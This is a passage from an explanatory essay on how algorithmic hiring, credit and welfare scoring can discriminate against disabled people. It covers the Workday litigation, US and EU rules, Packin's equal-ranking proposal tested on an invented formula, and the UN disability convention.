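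Hughes then alleged that hiring algorithms can rely on proxies for illness, such as medical leave or "patterns consistent with treatment and recovery". Lin let the claim proceed on 22 June. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, reported this as a refusal to dismiss the theory that employment gaps can indicate disability. That is accurate, but the ruling was narrower than it sounds. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, explain that Workday had objected that the new allegations went beyond the changes Lin had permitted, and she disagreed. She did not decide whether the theory is legally correct or whether Workday's software works this way. Workday denies wrongdoing and says its technology looks only at job qualifications.

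The plaintiffs asked Lin on 14 September to let them sue on behalf of nationwide classes, including one for disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November, as Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports from the filings. It argues that there is no single practice to challenge, because two companies built the three features at issue and trained them on different data, and each employer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. This contradicts Kim and Eisler, who cite Lin's description of the system as a "unified policy" in May 2025, when she provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to join the age claim together. More than 15,000 have done so. Workday says that for most of them, there is no evidence that its AI features scored them.

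Workday also says that the plaintiffs report the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that used a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that didn't. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because most applicants would expect rejection or silence from both groups. By the plaintiffs' figures, employers using Workday's recruiting system received over 356 million applications in 2024 and made over 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. A better comparison would use rejection rates for disabled and non-disabled applicants, but that data may not exist. The records Workday handed over don't contain applicants' ages. Lin will hear both sides on 9 March 2027.

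### Federal, state and city rules in late 2026

The EEOC supported Mobley early in the case and cited its own guidance on AI. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that the agency has since deleted that guidance. The deleted material includes the 2022 ADA document that gave the examples of Omar and Sasha. The deletion does not change the ADA, but employers and applicants have lost the plainest official account of how it applies to hiring software.

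On 23 April 2025 President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in enforcing civil rights laws. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department issued a legal opinion questioning whether disparate impact liability is constitutional under Title VII, the main federal law on race and sex discrimination at work. Neither the order nor the opinion can repeal a statute, and private plaintiffs can still sue.

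The constitutional argument is also weaker for disability. The argument is mainly that employers who fear liability for unequal results will start to classify people by race, which the Supreme Court permits only in very narrow circumstances. The Court has never treated classification by disability with the same suspicion. The ADA requires employers to treat some disabled people differently, and it doesn't let people without disabilities claim discrimination because they lack one. The screen-out rule is in the statute itself. The greater loss is in enforcement, since a federal agency can demand records that a rejected applicant can't see.

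Some states have moved the other way. Illinois now makes it a civil rights violation for employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups, including disabled people. Under California employment regulations in force since October 2025, automated tests of reaction time or dexterity may discriminate against people with certain disabilities, and employers may need to offer an accommodation. Connecticut's SB 5, in force since 1 October 2026, bars employers from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. These laws make liability clearer, but none gives B the results of other applicants.

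New York City's Local Law 144 comes closer to what Kim and Eisler want. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions must commission a yearly independent audit, publish a summary and tell candidates beforehand about the tool. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but the state comptroller criticised the city's enforcement in a December 2025 audit. The required audit compares selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity but not disability, so an employer can publish results that show no disparities even if no blind applicant can finish the test.

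## Would a rule of equal ranking work?

Packin's remedy takes up part of one sentence in the abstract of *Disability Discrimination Using Artificial Intelligence Systems and Social Scoring*, which calls for legislation requiring that similarly situated disabled and able-bodied people "receive the same algorithmic ranking". One attraction of this rule is that it would apply in every industry that ranks people, including lending and insurance, where US law now gives disabled people the least protection. Another is that it would cover discrimination "regardless of whether such discrimination is purposeful or inadvertent", so B would only have to compare two rankings, not prove what the employer was thinking.

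But she would have to compare her ranking with that of someone similarly situated, and the result depends on who that is. On the invented formula, which starts at 40 and adds 0.1 points per online contact and 2 per year of unbroken work, A scored 90 and B scored 58. A third applicant, C, has no disability and could do the job as well as the other two, but she spent years travelling. Like B, she has 100 contacts and 4 unbroken years, so she also scores 58. The employer interviews only applicants who score above 70.

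### Who is similarly situated to B?

On the narrowest reading, two people are similarly situated if the same facts about them go into the formula. B is then compared with C. Both score 58, so the employer has complied even though B gets no interview. Any fixed formula that doesn't use disability as an input passes this test. The rule would still catch a language model that marks an applicant down for a disclosed disability, which would be useful in lending, where the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't list disability. But Packin must want more than this, because she complains that the algorithms "equally apply" to everyone.

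She could instead mean people with the same real ability. All three applicants could do the job equally well, so B must get the same score as A. B must also get the same score as C, because C is able-bodied, so A and C must get the same score too. A rule meant to protect disabled people would then require everyone's score to measure only ability. No employer has such a score, and an employer that could observe ability directly wouldn't need to count contacts.

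A looser, more practical version of the rule would require that disabled people not score lower, on average, than non-disabled people who go on to perform equally well. A regulator could check this against later performance records, but only for people the employer hired, which excludes B.

Computer scientists have met the same difficulty with individual fairness, the principle that similar people should get similar outcomes. It needs a metric that defines how similar two people are for a given task. Trewin (2018), in *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities*, suggests that a metric for hiring might use relevant experience and test scores and leave out disability status. An investigator could then check a system by comparing similar applicants without knowing who is disabled, which helps because many people keep a disability private. Trewin also notes that the metric may include things that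 disability affects, such as the time someone takes on a test. In B's case, "relevant experience" is one of those things. In Packin's law, the metric would be "similarly situated", and legislators or judges would have to decide what it covers.

A third option is to give B the score she would have had without her illness. This fits the idea of discrimination well, but it requires a causal model, meaning an account of what the illness changed and what would have happened anyway. If the illness explains all six missing years of work and all 200 missing contacts, her score should be 90. If it caused the missing years but she would have had only 100 contacts anyway, her score should be 70, and she just misses the interview. We can't tell from any record which is right. The score is even harder to work out for someone born deaf, because there is no earlier career to project forward, and the same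 person with hearing might have had different schooling, friends and work.

If B's surroundings are part of what disables her, as the social model of disability holds, the right comparison may be with a B who is still ill but whose employers had let her work from home. She might then have 8 or 9 unbroken years of work.

### Equal selection rates

The last reading compares groups instead of individuals. It requires the employer to select the same proportion of disabled and non-disabled applicants, so whether B gets an interview depends on how she ranks among the other disabled applicants. This reading is the easiest of the four to audit, but it can fail to detect total exclusion.

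All 10 blind applicants in the earlier example failed the test, but it looked fair because half of the 100 disabled applicants passed, as did half of the applicants without disabilities. The 90 disabled applicants who were not blind had a pass rate of about 56% (50 of 90), slightly higher than that of applicants without disabilities, and this hid the exclusion of the blind applicants.

Checking each disability separately would solve the problem here, since a test that gave every blind applicant an even chance of passing would fail all 10 only about once in a thousand times. It works much less well with realistic numbers. In Trewin's own example, 1,000 people apply for a job, 50 of them disabled, and the employer shortlists 20. Equal rates would put one disabled person on the shortlist. Five applicants use a screen reader or magnifier, and an online test that isn't fully accessible slows them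 down. If every applicant had the same 2% chance, the shortlist would still include none of these five about 90% of the time, so an auditor who found none would learn almost nothing.

Trewin gives three reasons why group measures suit disability badly. First, disabilities differ in kind and severity and change over time, so the number of possible subgroups is enormous and most are tiny. Second, using such a measure requires knowing who is disabled, and applicants have good reason not to say. In a field experiment that Trewin cites, people who disclosed a spinal cord injury or Asperger's syndrome in a cover letter received 26% fewer positive responses from employers. Third, the measure can't allow for genuine differences between groups, though a difference that looks genuine may come from an inaccessible test.

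### The conflict with accommodation

The most serious objection to the rule is that disability law often requires an employer to treat someone differently. If software scores a résumé lower when the name suggests the applicant is Black, giving the résumé the same score under either name corrects the fault. A blind applicant whose screen reader can't interpret a test has no meaningful score to correct. She needs another version of the test and should then get whatever score she earns, which could be higher or lower than A's.

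Several researchers have argued for similar reasons that disability needs its own approach. Binns and Kirkham (2021), in *How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness*, call for an approach "fundamentally different" from the one used for other protected characteristics, because discrimination law and data protection law both apply differently to disability. Buyl, Cociancig and colleagues (2022), in *Tackling Algorithmic Disability Discrimination in the Hiring Process*, reach the same view about hiring on legal, ethical and technical grounds.

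OpenGlobalRights' *When algorithms decide who belongs* describes a case much like B's. Meenakshi, an engineering student in India, lost a year of school after a car accident at 16 left her with a permanent disability. According to the essay, many top technology companies automatically filter out applicants with gaps in their education, and their forms have no field for explaining a gap. The essay recommends adding such a field, letting applicants disclose a disability voluntarily, and replacing automatic rejection with human review. These changes would let Meenakshi explain her gap to a human reviewer, but they would not determine where she should rank.

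Packin could reasonably reply that people can be similarly situated *once accommodated*, so the employer makes the adjustments before comparing the applicants. Disregarding B's gaps raises her score to 70. She is still behind A because of her contacts, but if the job doesn't need online contacts, the employer can stop counting them for everyone. A and B then both score 60, and the employer has to lower its threshold. C scores 48 and has no complaint under the rule, because no disability caused her gaps.

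The abstracts give this reply only partial support. In the abstract of the earlier draft, *Disability Discrimination Using AI Systems, Social Media and Digital Platforms*, Packin calls for systems that "better accommodate the disabled". The wheelchair example there also supports the reply, since a ramp lets people reach the same place by different means. But the equal-ranking rule appears only in the published abstract, which doesn't mention accommodation or define "similarly situated". The reply is consistent with both abstracts and makes the rule much better, but Packin doesn't state it in either.

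It also means that most of the protection now comes from the accommodation, which the ADA already requires in hiring, rather than from the rule. Someone still has to decide which adjustments are reasonable, and B still has to find out that the formula penalises gaps before she can ask for one.

The rule's breadth, its first attraction, also causes trouble. In hiring, the respects that matter are those that affect the work. In life insurance, they might include the claims an insurer expects to pay. If expected claims count, B isn't similarly situated to a healthy customer, and the insurer may charge her more. Otherwise, the rule forbids pricing by health altogether. Legislators could defend either choice, but using one phrase for all industries leaves the decision to the courts. For benefits, equal ranking can be perverse, because an agency that ranks claimants by their need for disability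 support should rank disabled people higher. The rule makes more sense there for scores that estimate the likelihood of fraud.

### A right to be unnetworked

Five years earlier, Geslevich Packin and Lev-Aretz had proposed controlling what goes into a score instead of what comes out. Under their limited "right to be unnetworked", a lender could not seek or use information about an applicant's social ties to judge her creditworthiness. A lender that received such information unasked would not break the rule by having it, but could use it only under one of five exceptions:

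1. The information concerns people who have agreed to guarantee the loan.
2. The lender needs it to comply with the law.
3. The lender runs a special credit programme, under a written plan, for people whom ordinary scoring leaves out, such as immigrants, young adults or the recently widowed.
4. The lender needs it to prevent or detect fraud.
5. The applicant formally asks the lender to take it into account, which the article calls "social accommodation".

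A request under the fifth exception could help the applicant but never lower her score. No exception would allow lenders to independently use information about her contacts' own social ties.

The article considers two milder remedies and finds them insufficient. Disclosure has done little for people choosing mortgages and credit cards, who have limited time and attention for long documents. Disparate-impact claims would require access to source code and algorithms that companies protect as trade secrets. (Kim and Eisler are more hopeful about such claims, though they also want regulators to have more access.)

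Geslevich Packin and Lev-Aretz have a useful answer to lenders who say that social data predicts repayment. They accept that it may, but point out that US law already restricts lenders' use of medical information, even though knowing that an applicant is terminally ill would help predict whether she will repay. They modelled their proposal on that restriction.

The lender that used the invented formula accepted anyone with at least 55 points, and B qualified with 58. Without her contacts she has 48, so under a simple ban on social data she would lose the loan. The fifth exception gives her the right to ask the lender to count them, which would bring her back to 58 and get her the loan. The exception is cleverly designed, although a lender could raise its threshold if most applicants made the same request.

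The right doesn't help with B's gaps, because a record of unbroken work isn't information about social ties. It also covers only credit. Even if a legislature extended it to employers, B would have 48 points, or 58 on request, and would still fall short of an interview. A similar right to have gaps disregarded, with the same guarantee that asking can't count against the applicant, would address more of her problem. It would be closer to reasonable accommodation than to equal ranking.

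### The EU's ban on social scoring

The European Union has banned some social scoring outright. Article 5(1)(c) of its AI Act applies when all of these conditions hold:

- Someone markets, puts into service or uses an AI system to evaluate or classify people over a certain period of time.
- The evaluation is based on their social behaviour, or on known, inferred or predicted personal or personality characteristics.
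- The score leads to detrimental or unfavourable treatment.
- That treatment occurs in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or is unjustified or disproportionate to the person's social behaviour or its gravity, or both.

The ban covers companies as well as public authorities, but not most ordinary scoring for jobs and loans. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting and credit-scoring software as high-risk uses, which the Act permits if they meet certain requirements.

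The Brussels legal scholar Genicot, in *Scoring the European citizen in the AI era*, argues that the line between the two categories is much less clear than this suggests. Almost any AI score of an individual uses "personal characteristics", so whether a score is social depends on its use, not its design. A bank's lawful credit score could become a banned social score if an employer bought it to choose staff. Genicot supports this with the SCHUFA case of 2023, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score was an automated decision under data protection law because it played a decisive role in a lender's refusal of credit. On this view, selling a lending score to hiring managers, as Lenddo set out to do, would be risky in Europe.

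The Commission's guidelines are more cautious. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, they leave credit, insurance and fraud scoring outside the ban if it serves a clearly defined purpose and complies with other law. A credit score loses that protection if it relies on unrelated social data or leads to disproportionate treatment. The guidelines aren't binding, as the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices*, and the Court of Justice makes the final decision.

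The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, and penalties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. Enforcement is at an early stage. In September 2026, Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, announced that it had finished its first inspections for banned AI practices (*Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). No fine or judgment under the social scoring ban has come to light.

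Denmark also has the dispute closest to Packin's worry about benefits. Amnesty International UK's *Denmark* reports that the welfare authority, Udbetaling Danmark, uses AI tools to select people for fraud investigations, and that they risk discriminating against disabled people, among others. Amnesty suggests that the system is banned social scoring. Hoosen (2024), in *Denmark's AI-Driven Welfare System raises concerns over privacy and discrimination*, reports that the authority denies this and defends its practices as lawful. Detecting fraud is a defined purpose, which favours the authority. Much may depend on whether the tools use data unrelated to benefits. According to BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI*, the guidelines treat scoring by welfare agencies as banned when it uses such data.

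If B applied for her job in Europe, the ban might remove her contacts from the score, because they came from a social network and the employer is using them to hire. The gaps in her work history are harder to challenge, because she gave that history to employers to get a job, so the context is the same. She could argue that the low score is unjustified, but that condition refers to "social behaviour", which Genicot takes to mean something for which a person could be held responsible, and illness doesn't qualify. The ban also covers only AI systems, and a fixed formula with three terms probably isn't one.

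### The UN disability convention

The Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities comes closest to addressing B's complaint. It treats disability much as the social model does, and it counts the denial of reasonable accommodation as discrimination. In *General comment No. 6*, the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2018) criticises states whose laws still treat disability as a matter of charity or medicine.

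Krupiy and Scheinin (2023), in *Disability Discrimination in the Digital Realm*, apply the convention to automated decisions. They argue that the use of AI can itself "construct a disability". B illustrates how that could happen. Her illness left her able to do this job, but a formula that counts interruptions keeps her from it. Krupiy and Scheinin propose a test for digital discrimination based on disability, which courts and other bodies could adopt by interpreting the existing treaty, without an amendment. They then develop a similar test for international human rights law in general. This test would not depend on a list of protected characteristics, so it might even apply to C, whom no disability rule covers.

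For B, the advantage over equal ranking is that she could show an employer had denied her an accommodation without finding an able-bodied counterpart. She could object that the employer gave her no way to explain the gaps. Quinn (2021), writing as UN special rapporteur in *Rights of persons with disabilities*, adds that AI might improve the search for accommodations if people tailored it to individual circumstances. For instance, a hiring system could ask B about a gap before deducting points for it.

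The convention is hard to enforce because it binds states, so B would normally have to rely on national law that applies it to private employers. The United States signed the convention in 2009 but has never ratified it.
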